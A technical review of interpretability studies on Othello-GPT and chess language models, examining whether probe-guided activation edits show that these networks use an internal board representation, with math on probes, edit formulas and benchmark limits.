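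Li and colleagues also compared the maps with those from a method that needs less computation because it requires no edited runs. For each square, it measures how closely the direction that makes the predicted move more likely matches the direction that strengthens the probe's reading of that square. The resulting maps did not match the rules of Othello well. The researchers suspect that the network's route from board to moves is too complicated for a single gradient to capture. If so, the maps from full edits did better because the later layers ran on the altered activation.

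Hazineh and colleagues made similar maps with edits at layer 6 of their own network, and included moves that were illegal on the real board. Changes that would make an illegal move legal raised that move's score, and changes that would make a legal move illegal lowered its score. They describe these maps as only a qualitative demonstration.

### Limits of the benchmark

Each of Li and colleagues' test cases changed a single square. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) later reported near-zero errors with simpler edits, even when they changed several squares at once. They also made sure that every target board had a different set of legal moves from the original. Without this check, a benchmark can include cases in which making no edit gets a perfect score.

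The test is unusually easy to score because Othello-GPT is a toy model, and a short program can list the legal moves on any board, including boards that legal play can't reach. Kenneth Li points out in The Gradient that we know at best a small part of the "world" that a language model might represent. With such a model, we rarely have a complete list of right answers to check an edit against.

The benchmark compares the edit only with no edit, and Lee and colleagues still use that baseline. A random change of the same size would show how easily any disturbance to the activations shifts the predictions, much as erasing random directions did in the BERT experiment by Elazar and colleagues. The saliency maps are a partial substitute, since edits to irrelevant discs mostly left the move's probability unchanged, but they cover only a few positions. The missing comparison does not make the low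 error less impressive, because a random change would be very unlikely to produce exactly the legal moves of a chosen board.

A more informative comparison would use real games. For a reachable target board, a researcher could find a list of moves that leads to it, run the network on that list without any edit, and compare the results with those of the edited run. The error count cannot replace this comparison, because it measures only the final predictions, not whether the network computed them in its usual way.

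## Whether legal moves after the edit show that the model uses its board

Li and colleagues take the success of their edits as evidence that Othello-GPT computes its moves from the board that its activations represent. The argument has four premises:

1. The edit's loss contains the probe's reading of one square and nothing about moves.
2. The legality of a move depends on that square together with other squares, which the edit does not target.
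3. No legal game leads to half of the target boards, so the network cannot have memorised which moves follow them.
4. When researchers edit only the deepest layers, the probe reports the target board but the network's moves do not adapt to it.

The conclusion is that the layers after the edit compute the moves from the edited board.

The argument depends mostly on the first two premises. In the game where Black opens at C4, turning D4 white makes B4 legal for White, because B4 is empty and C4 is black. If C4 were empty, the same edit should leave B4 illegal. A network that raised B4's score whenever D4 was white would be right on the first board but wrong on the second. To be right on both boards, some part of the network downstream of the edit has to combine the new colour of D4 with the colours around it. With a nonlinear probe, the direction of the edit varies with the rest of the activation,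 but nothing in the loss favours variations that produce the right moves.

The third premise rules out a network that has only stored whole games or boards, but not one that has learned each line separately, because an impossible board can still consist of familiar lines. For example, no game reaches the five-disc board with three black and two white discs, but the row that makes B4 legal on it (an empty square, a black disc, a white disc) is common in real games.

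The fourth premise shows that changing the probe's reading does not by itself change the moves.

### Nanda's verdict

In 2023, Nanda distrusted this experiment's method because gradient descent is so powerful that it can easily make a model "wildly diverge" from the way it originally worked. He also thought that anyone who really understood the network's internals should be able to change them with much simpler tools. Even so, he called the result "very strong evidence" that the probe had found something real and that the network's computation depends on it. The network had turned an edited board into legal moves, which is not a trivial computation.

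These reactions are compatible because they concern different questions. The edit changes activations, not weights, so the machinery that turned the edited board into moves was already in the network. If gradient descent had merely disrupted the network, we would expect bad predictions, not moves that are legal on the chosen board. Nanda therefore has good reason to be confident that the machinery exists. His distrust concerns whether the network uses it the same way during ordinary play or whether the edit switched on something that is normally inactive, and the error counts cannot settle that question.

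### Rival explanations

The edit may have changed something that is only correlated with the colour of D4. In ordinary games, a disc's colour is correlated with its neighbours' colours and with whether the last move turned it over. A probe trained on ordinary games can rely on these correlates, and gradient descent will then change them too.

The low error rates suggest that this is not the whole explanation. If the edit had changed the neighbours' colours as well, moves that depend on those neighbours would often have come out wrong. But the benchmark cannot detect changes to discs that don't affect which moves are legal. The original data are therefore consistent with an edit that changes the colour of D4 and several other things.

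Later work gives some reason to think that such correlates play a small part. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" that were right 99.4% of the time. They then removed the directions these probes used and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes were right only 33% of the time, which the paper describes as chance. One round of erasure was enough here, whereas Elazar and colleagues had to repeat it in BERT. If the activations had held a second linear copy of the square's state, or strong linear correlates of it, the new probes should have found them.

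The 33% figure is a little odd. A probe that always answered "empty" would normally be right on about 47% of squares, so 33% is chance accuracy only if the three answers were weighted equally. The test also cannot detect copies that only a nonlinear probe could read.

Alternatively, the edits may change the move scores directly. The last edit comes just before the final linear map, so if a square's direction overlaps with a move's direction, editing the square would change that move's score. Nanda expects the direction for "A4 is empty" to partly overlap with the direction that raises the score of A4, because nobody can play on an occupied square. An edit that fills or empties a square might therefore change the score of a move there without any further computation.

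This can't explain the results of changing a disc's colour, which affects moves on other squares in ways that depend on the discs in between. Li and colleagues' data rule it out for these changes, because edits confined to the deepest layers did not produce the right moves. Editing only a single earlier layer can also change the predictions.

The original data do not rule out a third rival explanation, that the probe codes the board differently from the network. This explanation turned out to be correct. Li and colleagues took the network's code to be nonlinear, but Nanda found that it is linear in terms of "mine" and "yours".

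The edits had worked despite this mistake, and their success made it more convincing. Nanda writes that he took that success as moderate evidence for a nonlinear representation. Before the answer was known, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the probe was computing on top of a linear code, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the paper, thought the code was nonlinear. A successful edit shows that the probe's gradient leads to activations that the later layers read as the target board, but not that the researcher has correctly described how those layers read it.

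### Neurons that read patterns on the board

Researchers can also look in the network's weights, without editing anything, for the computation that derives moves from the board. If later layers use the board, some of their neurons should take the colours of particular squares as input.

Nanda found such a neuron, number 1393, in the sixth of the eight layers (layer 5 in his numbering, which starts from 0). It appears to respond when C0 is empty, D1 holds an opposing disc and E2 holds one of the player's own. Nanda also numbers squares from 0, so these three form a diagonal starting at the edge of the board. This makes C0 a legal move, because a disc there would trap the one on D1.

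A neuron can detect such a combination with a weighted sum and a threshold. In simplified form, let $e$, $t$ and $m$ each equal 1 if the condition on C0, D1 or E2 holds, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{output} = \text{ReLU}(e + t + m - 2)$$

is 1 when all three conditions hold and 0 in every other case. The activation contains a direction for each condition, so the neuron's input weights only need to point along the sum of those three directions.

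Nanda found this neuron before he had a working linear probe. He noticed that some neurons were active on every other move. This one seemed to detect a white disc on D1 and a black one on E2 on odd moves, with the colours reversed on even moves, which suggested to him that the network codes discs as "mine" and "yours". He then compared the neuron's input weights with the probe's directions, which accounted for 64% of the input. In the positions from 50 games that activated the neuron most, D1 always held an opposing disc and E2 one of the player's own.

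Nanda noted that the neuron's direct effect on the move scores did not seem to fit this interpretation. Still, the evidence comes from ordinary games and suggests that part of the network reads the board in the encoding the linear probe found, which the edits alone could not show.

Earlier layers seem to compute the board itself by cruder rules. Singh and colleagues describe one from previous work: if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a neuron in the second layer pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, because a move at A4 may well have captured the discs on B4 and C4. But the opponent may have played A4 to capture discs in another direction. If B4 and C4 belong to the player and D4 is empty, the row does not change, and the rule gives the wrong answer for all three squares.

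Other rules then have to correct the error. On this analysis, the network works out the board by adding up the effects of many rules that are usually right, rather than by following a single procedure. Researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

Nanda explains why a transformer might work like this. It has only a few layers and must compute the boards at all positions in parallel, so it can't compute the board after each move from the board before it, as a programmer would. By the time a layer holds the finished board for move 19, that layer can no longer use it to compute the board for move 20.

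### Extracting the rules and testing them

Singh and colleagues automated the search for such neurons. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from the state of every square, the last move and the discs that move flipped. Each tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether D1 holds an opposing disc, and gives a prediction at the end of each path. A path that ends in high activation is a list of conditions joined by AND, and if a tree has several such paths, they are joined by OR, which is also the form of the rule for legal moves.

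The decision trees used 6,000 games and had a maximum depth of four. In the sixth layer, they explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Replacing rule-like neurons with their trees' predictions left the network's legal moves largely intact. Removing those neurons, or fixing them at their average activation, sharply reduced performance, especially in the sixth and seventh layers.

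The location of these neurons helps to explain Li and colleagues' results. An edit that starts after layer 4 changes the board before the neurons in the sixth and seventh layers use it, while an edit that starts after layer 7 comes too late to affect them. Hazineh and colleagues similarly suggest that the board is fully developed in the middle layers and that the rest of the network uses it to choose moves.

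Singh and colleagues then tested individual rules. For each of the 60 squares where a player can move, they chose two three-square patterns that make a move there legal, one on a diagonal and one on a row or column. They randomly picked one as the target, found the neurons whose trees matched it, and set those neurons to zero. If the trees are right, this should lower the move's probability much more in positions where the target pattern makes the move legal than in positions where only the other pattern does.

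| What happened to the move | Target pattern, all 60 squares | Other pattern, all 60 squares | Target pattern, 48 outer squares | Other pattern, 48 outer squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original probability | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Fell below 5% | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Fell below 1% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

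The effect is clearly specific to the target pattern, but its apparent size depends on the measure. Singh and colleagues emphasise a roughly five- to tenfold difference, which holds for the two strictest measures on the outer squares. The average fall in probability is only about twice as large for the target pattern. Even on the outer squares, the move keeps more than a tenth of its original probability in about two thirds of cases.

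Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms, but part of the gap may have a simpler cause. Although they left out positions where both patterns hold, a third line may still make the move legal, and the neurons for that line would keep the move's probability up. The trees also miss longer lines, because a line with three trapped discs involves five squares and a path with four tests cannot check them all.

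In 2026, Cao and colleagues studied three kinds of illegal moves: moves onto occupied squares, moves that trap no disc, and moves that would be legal only for the other player. Linear probes on the network's activations could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and also separate the three kinds. The directions for the three kinds pointed partly away from one another, so the network does not seem to treat all illegal moves alike.

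Their other test needed no labels. They measured how far the activation moves from one position to the next, and checked whether this distance changes when a game contains an illegal move. Given a random legal move and a random illegal one, a score based on this distance ranked them correctly about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better on illegal moves that trap nothing (76%) than on moves to occupied squares (60%).

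This is weaker evidence than the ablations that the model uses its board. The network's last step is a linear map from activations to move scores, so information about legality has to become linearly readable at some point, however the network computes it. Cao and colleagues leave causal questions to future work, including whether pushing an activation towards a type of violation would make the network produce that violation.

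### Whether many local rules amount to using a board

If the network uses hundreds of local rules, one could object that it doesn't compute legality from a board. This objection is much stronger for some rules than for others.

The rule that corner moves are more often legal late in the game uses the move number and ignores the discs, so a network with only such rules would not be using a board. But the neuron that detects an empty C0, an opposing disc on D1 and a friendly disc on E2 applies the rule of the game exactly to the state of those three squares.

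A full set of such detectors would not be very large. A move is legal because of a particular line, which is defined by the square, the direction and the number of discs trapped. The 60 squares where players can move give 960 combinations. A network that checked all 960 would apply the rules of Othello perfectly. It would have no general concept of a line to carry over to a larger board, but it would still compute legality from the board it was given. The list is tiny compared with the number of possible games, so it has little in common with a table of memorised sequences.

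*Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, gives the example of Maha, who must fetch her children from school by a route she has never driven. She might use a map, or she might take every right turn. Either could work, so her arrival alone would not tell us which she had used. The paper allows that a heuristic can rely on representations, provided the behaviour it supports is robust enough in the setting we want to explain.

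In Othello-GPT, the edits can distinguish rules that read the board from rules that bypass it, because changing the board that the network represents should alter the output of only the first kind. After the edits, the highest-ranked moves were nearly always the legal ones on the new board, so rules that bypass the board cannot have much influence on that ranking. The rules that compute the board may still be crude, which would make the board less accurate but would not show that the network ignores it.

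The amount of space the board takes up also suggests that the model uses it. Nanda estimates that the board occupies about 128 of the residual stream's 512 dimensions, and notes that cruder heuristics would need much less capacity but would perform worse. Training would be unlikely to produce such a large representation if it did not improve the model's predictions.

The model may rely less on its board late in the game. Hazineh and colleagues found that their edits worked less well there, and suggest that the model may then rely on surface statistics because few continuations remain. The probability it gives to illegal moves is also highest near the end. These observations fit their suggestion, but they could also arise if the model computes the board with crude rules that fail more often when the board is crowded.

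### A definition of a causal world model

The dispute over local rules is partly about words, and in 2025 Li and colleagues tried to make the words precise. They cut the network at some layer into a first part $f_1$, which turns inputs into activations, and a second part $f_2$, which turns activations into outputs. A world model is then a simplified picture $M$ of the world that a simple function $g$ can read from the activations. In Othello-GPT, $M$ is the board and $g$ is the probe. If $\alpha$ turns a game $w$ into a list of moves and $\varphi_1$ turns it into a board, the condition is

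$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi_1(w)$$

which says that the probe reads the right board.

Two further conditions exclude trivial cases. The world model is "learned" if no equally simple function could read it from the input. Which squares are occupied can be computed linearly from the move list, so with a linear probe only the colours of the discs could count as learned. The world model is "emergent" if no simple function could read it from the output. That seems plausible for Othello, because a list of legal moves doesn't determine the colours of many discs.

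None of this involves the network using the board. For that, Li and colleagues add a function $h$ that picks out one aspect of the output, here the set of top-ranked moves, and a function $\varphi_2$ that predicts this aspect from $M$. Here $\varphi_2$ is the rules of Othello. (If $M$ codes discs as black and white, it must also include whose turn it is.) The world model is "causal" if, for an activation $z$,

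$$h(f_2(z)) = \varphi_2(g(z))$$

The moves that the rest of the network predicts from $z$ are the legal moves on the board that the probe reads from $z$.

Checking this equation on ordinary activations shows little about whether the network uses its board. If a network predicted legal moves by a method that ignores the board, and a probe still read the board correctly, both sides of the equation would equal the legal moves of the actual game. To find out whether $f_2$ depends on the board, researchers have to test activations for which the probe's board differs from the one that the moves produced. Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing the equation on activations that real inputs don't produce.

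Their definition does not say how far outside. The equation cannot hold everywhere, because the probe reads only part of the activation, and someone could scramble the rest until the predictions were useless. Anyone who claims that a world model is causal therefore needs to specify the region of activations in which the equation is supposed to hold. Nanda's worry about gradient descent is in effect that the edits moved the activations outside any region that matters for ordinary play. Li and colleagues do allow for "local" world models that hold only for some states of the world, and a claim could be limited to some activations in the same way.

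Under a stronger condition, a world model is "causally complete" if it determines the whole output. Othello-GPT trained on random games could come close, since it should give equal probability to every legal move. If the board determines the output, two move lists that lead to the same board, with the same player to move, should produce the same predictions. This can be tested without any edit. Cao and colleagues cite work by Keyon Vafa and others in which the network trained on championship games failed this test, predicting a move after one opening and rejecting it after another that led to the same board. The network trained on random games did not show this fault.

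Real networks satisfy such equations only approximately. Li and colleagues say a partial fit should count as evidence for a world model that explains part of a system's behavior. They say Othello-GPT seems to combine a world model with brittle heuristics.

The original edits fit the definition awkwardly. The definition requires a cut through which all information passes, which in a transformer means every position at one layer, but Li and colleagues edited one position at several layers. They now describe this as a set of edits at several cuts, and compare the residual stream to scratch paper on which some layers are still writing the board while others are already reading it.

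This explains why editing several layers works better, but it does not fully resolve the difficulty. The equation describes activations passing through an undisturbed $f_2$, and researchers disturb $f_2$ when they edit again after every layer. Edits to a single layer test the equation more directly.

### What philosophers take the result to license

Philosophers mostly accept that the edits show something about whether the model uses its board, but they disagree about how much. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) start from Jerry Fodor's requirement that representations help cause behavior. They regard the edits as direct evidence that the network's board representation meets this requirement, and that the probe did not work out the board by itself. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) goes further, concluding from later, linear edits that the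 represented board "causally determines the model's outputs". That is too strong if it means that nothing else affects the outputs, because Singh and colleagues' ablations do not rule out other mechanisms.

*Representation in large language models* sets four conditions for a state to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must be able to exploit that information, the system must show robust behavior related to the thing, and the state must play a causal role in that behavior. Probes provide evidence about the first two conditions, and interventions about the fourth. Some philosophers also require that a representation can be wrong. Othello-GPT arguably meets this condition after an edit, because its activation then represents a board that the moves did not produce, and the network predicts moves that are legal on that board.

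*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Othello-GPT as a case of understanding a changing state of the world, and retells a thought experiment by Kenneth Li. A crow outside a window hears two people calling out Othello moves and starts calling out legal ones. The players find seeds on its perch, laid out like the board. If they move some seeds and the crow then calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement, it is hard to deny that the crow uses the seeds.

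The crow analogy leaves out the difficulty with gradient descent. Moving a seed creates an arrangement that the crow could have made, but an optimiser that changes 512 numbers may produce an activation unlike any in ordinary play, even though the probe decodes a clear board from it.

Other limits would remain even if the edits were flawless. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that Othello's rules, like a grammar, allow some moves and forbid others. They doubt that modelling such a system is enough for a robust model of physical causes. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, grants that Othello-GPT has a board representation and uses it to predict moves, but denies that this shows it can acquire new representations. Someone can find routes on a map perfectly and still be unable to draw a map of another town. The AI researcher Andrew Ng concluded from the Othello work that language models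 "build world models". Wu accepts this as a claim about using a board, but says it leaves open whether the trained network could work out the rules of another game from examples.

Ng's claim was also about language models in general, and most of the evidence from other models is about what they represent. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, among them LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and found that they learned very similar board features. This makes it less likely that the board is a quirk of one small network, but it doesn't show whether each model uses those features to choose moves.

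*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes Othello-GPT as modeling a system made up of a process that updates a board and a constraint on which moves are legal. The edits provide evidence about the constraint but do not test the updates, because Li and colleagues score only the next move. Testing the updates would require continuing the game from the edited board and checking whether later captures follow from it. The network cannot compute each board from the finished board before it, so editing one board might well have little effect on later boards.

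## Repeating the test with simpler edits

In March 2023, Nanda changed Othello-GPT's predicted moves by reversing a single coordinate of one activation, without gradient descent. He could do this because he had worked out how the network represents the discs.

### Discs coded as mine or yours

For each square, the network records whether the disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. After Black opens at C4, the disc on D4 is black and it is White's turn, so the network codes the disc as "yours". If White replies at C5, the disc on D4 stays black, but it is now Black's turn, so the network codes it as "mine".

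Nanda points out that representing discs as "mine" or "yours" suits a network that predicts both players' moves. If every disc changes colour, White's legal moves become Black's, so the network can use the same neurons for both players.

The coding defeats a linear probe for black and white. Let $s$ be 1 if the disc is "mine" and $-1$ if it is "yours", and let $\tau$ be 1 if Black is to move and $-1$ if White is. The disc is black exactly when $s = \tau$. Even if the activation stores both numbers, a linear probe can only compute a sum $as + b\tau + k$. That sum would have to be positive in both cases where the disc is black and negative in both cases where it is white:

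$$a+b+k>0,\quad -a-b+k>0,\quad a-b+k<0,\quad -a+b+k<0$$

Adding the first two conditions gives $k>0$, and adding the last two gives $k<0$, so no weights work. A probe with two hidden units has no such problem, because

$$\text{ReLU}(s+\tau-1)+\text{ReLU}(-s-\tau-1)$$

is 1 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. Nanda's conjecture was that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe combined the turn and the disc's owner in some such way.

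The conjecture requires the turn to be readable from the activations, and later work suggests that it is. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained a new network of the same design on 5 million random games. Linear probes read the next player from its activations more than 99% of the time. Baldwin also edited the turn by adding the direction for "Black to move" after layer 1 when White was to move. The board read by the probes did not change immediately, but over the next few layers the network rebuilt most of it with "mine" and "yours" swapped. The network seems to use the turn when it computes the board.

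Linear probes are much more accurate when the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. On their own network, Hazineh and colleagues found that probes for black and white were right on about 75% of squares at every layer. With "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose from 90.8% after layer 1 to 99.5% after layer 6. Garg tested whether adding the activations improved a linear predictor that already had a record of who placed each disc. For black and white, adding them lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. For "mine" and "yours", it raised accuracy by 18 points from 80.8%.

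Nanda's own evidence came from training one probe on Black's turns and another on White's. Both probes were nearly perfect, and their directions were almost exact opposites, as the coding implies. He left out the first and last five moves of each game, which made the task somewhat easier than Li and colleagues' version. Hazineh and colleagues found that nearly all attention heads in layers 3 and 4 of their network attend to only one player's moves, which also fits the coding.

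### Reversing one coordinate

For each square, Nanda subtracted the probe's "yours" direction from its "mine" direction and scaled the result to length 1. Call this vector $v$. The activation's coordinate along it, $v \cdot x$, is positive when the network codes the disc as "mine" and negative when it codes it as "yours". The edit reverses the coordinate and multiplies it by a scale $c$:

$$x' = x - (1+c)(v \cdot x)\,v$$

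The new coordinate along $v$ is $-c\,(v \cdot x)$. At $c = 1$ the edited activation is a mirror image of the original, with the same length and the same components perpendicular to $v$. Nanda made this change once, after layer 4 (the fifth layer, counting from 0), and then ran the remaining three layers.

The first attempt worked with $c = 1$. Later attempts needed tuning, and Nanda tried scales from 0 to 16. In one case where the edit failed, he got good results by moving it one layer earlier.

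Tuning is needed partly because the formula makes the size of the edit depend on the coordinate's original size. If the coordinate is 3, a scale of 1 moves it to $-3$. But if the network codes the disc only weakly, at 0.2, the same scale moves it to $-0.2$, which may be too small to affect later layers. Nanda suspected that taking the coordinate's absolute size into account would work better.

Nanda considered these edits the weakest part of his investigation. They were case studies without a benchmark, and changing two discs at once had a weaker and more fragile effect. The newly legal moves also scored too low. In an unedited game, legal moves have a log probability near $-2$ and illegal ones near $-11$. Nanda reasonably argues that even raising a move from $-11$ to $-4$ is a major effect, but that still gives the move a probability of only about 2%, compared with about 14% for moves that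 were legal all along. Such an edit would still score zero errors on Li and colleagues' metric if the newly legal move ranked above every illegal one.

Nanda offers several reasons for the low scores. He had trained the probe on a later layer than the one he edited, and the network may compute the board over several layers. Li and colleagues had also trained the network with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages it to keep spare copies of information.

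### The benchmark with vector addition

Nanda and colleagues then ran the systematic test that the case studies lacked, on 1,000 positions. Their edit adds a direction from a linear probe:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, p_d$$

Here $d$ is the desired state of the square ("mine", "yours" or "empty"), $p_d$ is the probe's direction for that state, and $\alpha$ is the scale. They applied the edit at every layer and counted errors the same way Li and colleagues had.

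| Change to the square | No edit | Gradient edit | Vector edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove the disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Each wrong move counts as two errors, so the vector edit left about 50 wrong moves over the whole benchmark when changing a disc's colour, and the gradient edit left about 60. That difference is too small to say which is better. The vector edit was clearly better at removing discs, leaving about 10 wrong moves compared with the gradient edit's 55.

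The "empty" direction may work so well because it cancels a simple signal. When someone plays on a square, attention heads in the first layer write this into the residual stream. Nanda and colleagues compared what the heads write with the probe's "empty" direction and found that the two point in nearly opposite directions, with an average cosine of $-0.86$. (The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and $-1$ for exact opposites.)

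They also found a direction for "captured on the latest move". When they subtracted it for a disc the latest move had turned over, errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. So the network's predictions depend on this information too, although changing it works less well than changing the disc's owner.

Late in the game, the network seems to have a second way of finding legal moves. From about move 30, it sometimes picked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes first read the whole board correctly, and this became more common towards the end. But vector edits still reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11 on 1,000 positions after move 30, so the internal board still has a strong influence on the final ranking.

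Lee and colleagues later reported near-zero errors, but they tried ten scales, from 0.25 to 2.5, on every test case. For edits to several squares, they tried every combination of scales, so two squares took 100 attempts. If they kept the best attempt in each case, the result shows that a suitable edit exists, but not that anyone could pick it without knowing the right moves. They also counted any move with a probability above 1% as a prediction, so a newly legal move at 2% would pass.

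### Edits towards the board after another real move

Hazineh and colleagues trained a map from boards back to activations, instead of adding a fixed direction, so that the target board could be decoded from the result with the linear probe. Because each target board followed from another real move, they could compare the scores from the edited run with those from an ordinary run, which Li and colleagues had not done. They compared only the scores, not the activations that led to them, so the edited run may still have reached similar scores in an unusual way.

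Hazineh and colleagues' weaker results late in the game appear to conflict with Nanda and colleagues' good results after move 30, but the tests were very different. Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time and compared the full set of scores, whereas Nanda and colleagues edited every layer and checked only the top-ranked moves. A weaker effect late in the game does not necessarily mean that the network has stopped using its internal board.

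Hazineh and colleagues also edited smaller networks. In a one-layer network, linear probes read the board about as well as they do after the first layer of the full network, but editing the board did not steer the moves. They conclude that shallow networks do not use the board to choose moves. This conclusion may be too strong, because an edit after the only layer leaves only the final linear map to turn the new board into moves. A four-layer network with one attention head per layer responded to edits much like the full one.

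### Spillover between squares

Baldwin added probe directions at a single layer and got cleaner results than Nanda had. In one example, an edit after layer 4 changed two discs, and the network gave the newly legal moves about the same probability as the other legal moves. Single-layer edits could even put a disc on an empty square, although in the training games a square outside the centre is always empty until a player moves there.

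In another example, Baldwin turned the disc on A1 from white to black, which should not have affected the legal moves. But the network then gave a low probability to the legal move B4. The probes showed that the edit had also turned B2 black. The network's predictions fitted the board that the probes read after the edit, not the one Baldwin intended.

This happens when the directions for two squares are not at right angles. If $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the directions for A1 and B2, both of length 1, then adding $\alpha v_A$ changes the coordinate for B2 as well:

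$$v_B \cdot (x + \alpha v_A) = v_B \cdot x + \alpha\,(v_A \cdot v_B)$$

Suppose the overlap $v_A \cdot v_B$ is 0.2 and the coordinate for B2 is $-1$. With $\alpha = 3$, the coordinate becomes $-0.4$ and B2 keeps its colour. With $\alpha = 10$, it becomes 1 and B2 changes colour. A larger edit than necessary therefore risks changing the neighbours too.

Baldwin found that adjacent squares have more similar directions, but could not tell whether the overlap comes from the network or from the probe. A probe for A1 may learn to use B2 as a weak clue, because the two discs' colours are correlated.

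Lee and colleagues' work suggests that both contribute. They trained a probe that represents each square by its own vector, then measured how much the similarity of two squares' vectors depends on the distance between the squares in rows and columns. For Othello-GPT, distance explained 54% of the variation in similarity. When they kept the same boards but replaced the network's activations with synthetic ones, in which each state of each square had a random direction, distance still explained 24%. The statistics of the boards therefore produce some of the pattern by themselves, and the network's activations add more.

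Edits to properties other than discs can also spill over. Baldwin trained another network on games whose players favoured one corner of the board, choosing the available move closest to it 80% of the time. Linear probes identified the favoured corner with up to 99% accuracy, but that accuracy did not guarantee a usable edit. Adding the direction for a different corner immediately disturbed the network's internal board, though later layers gradually repaired it. With tuning, the edit sometimes changed the top-ranked move, but it never removed the old preference. Larger edits made the network give all moves similar probabilities, whether or not they were legal.

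### Replacing the whole board

Baldwin thought it infeasible to change ten or more discs by adding their directions one by one, because of this spillover, and instead set all 64 squares at once. The probe's matrix $W$ turns the 512 numbers of an activation into 192 scores, three for each square. If $y$ is the list of scores wanted for the new board, the replacement activation is

$$x' = W^{+} y$$

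where $W^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $W$. It gives the shortest activation whose scores come as close as possible to $y$. The old activation does not appear in the formula, so the edit erases everything that the probe does not read. The result lies in a space of at most 192 dimensions, which leaves at least 320 of the original 512 empty.

The network stayed coherent after this kind of replacement in the middle layers, although Baldwin had expected otherwise. After a replacement at layer 4, its probabilities were imperfect, but it still clearly separated legal moves from illegal ones on the new board.

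Baldwin then tested about 28,000 replacements and measured how much probability the network assigned to illegal moves. Replacements at layers 4 and 5 worked best. When the replacement was at an earlier layer, the board mostly reverted to that of the real game, because attention in later layers still drew information from the original moves. Replacements at later layers erased computation the network had already done to find legal moves.

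The sample may be less varied than its size suggests. Baldwin combined every partial sequence from one game with every partial sequence from another. With 59 positions in each game and 8 layers, one pair of games already gives $59 \times 59 \times 8 = 27{,}848$ combinations, so the test may involve only two games.

Even so, whole-board replacement is good evidence that the middle layers' board code is nearly enough for the remaining layers to produce legal moves. It also shows that legal moves after an edit are poor evidence that the edit stayed within the natural distribution. The network produced fairly sensible moves from an activation with most of its dimensions empty, which is very unlikely to occur in play.

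### The same edits in chess

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained networks with 8 and 16 layers on the text of 16 million human chess games. Linear probes identified a square's contents with up to 99.6% accuracy when they treated White's and Black's turns separately.

For each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found the piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square. He then sampled five moves and checked whether they were legal on a board without the piece. The edit raised the share of legal moves from 40.5% to 92.0% in the 16-layer network and from 41.0% to 90.4% in the 8-layer network. This edit, too, spilled over to other squares in Karvonen's example, where deleting a white pawn from C2 made the probe's readings of the other white pawns less distinct.

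Editing only the fifth layer of the smaller network worked nearly as well, with 85.5% legal moves. Editing only the first layer gave 7.7%, far below the rate with no edit, so that edit evidently did damage.

In a blog post about the same work, *Manipulating Chess-GPT’s World Model*, Karvonen reports that he also tried gradient descent on the activations, using the linear probe, but plain subtraction worked better. He says a more complicated method might have done better with further tuning, so this does not show that gradient descent is worse in general.

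If the scale was too small, the network made the same illegal moves as before, and if it was too large, the network produced random characters. When Karvonen searched for a scale separately for each move, in about 98% of cases he found one that gave a legal move. The gap between 92% and 98% suggests roughly how much a search like Lee and colleagues' can improve a result.

Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, studied the scale systematically in a 12-layer chess network. Their edit sets the size of the change relative to the activation:

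$$x' = x + \eta\,\frac{u}{\lVert u \rVert}\,\lVert \text{LayerNorm}(x) \rVert$$

Here $u$ is the direction for removing a piece, and LayerNorm is the step that rescales an activation before a layer uses it. At $\eta = 0.3$, the added vector is 30% as long as the rescaled activation. They tried values from 0 to 2 on the first 25 moves of 500 games. With a suitable value, about 92% of the network's probability went to legal moves, but the range of suitable values was narrow. Its centre roughly followed

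$$H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7e^{-x}$$

where $x$ is the move number. This falls quickly towards 0.3 in the first few moves. The range also narrowed as games went on. Davis and Sukthankar suggest that activations hold more detailed information later in a game, which a large edit can overwrite.

*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) compared these linear-probe edits with edits based on sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split activations into many separate features. The model gave 88% of its probability to legal moves after linear-probe edits and 41% after sparse-autoencoder edits.

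Davis and colleagues also included a control that the Othello benchmark lacks. Across 498,058 edits, they found that adding a random vector barely changed the probability of legal moves. They scaled every vector by the same formula, so the effect of the probe's vector must depend on its direction, not just its size. However, a random vector tests only one way of moving activations outside their natural distribution. It is probably almost orthogonal to any particular direction that later layers use, unlike a probe's direction.

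Probes decoded the board most accurately in layers 7 and 8, but edits worked best in earlier layers. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to where to edit, as Hazineh and colleagues had found in Othello.

### Editing one game's board with another game's probe

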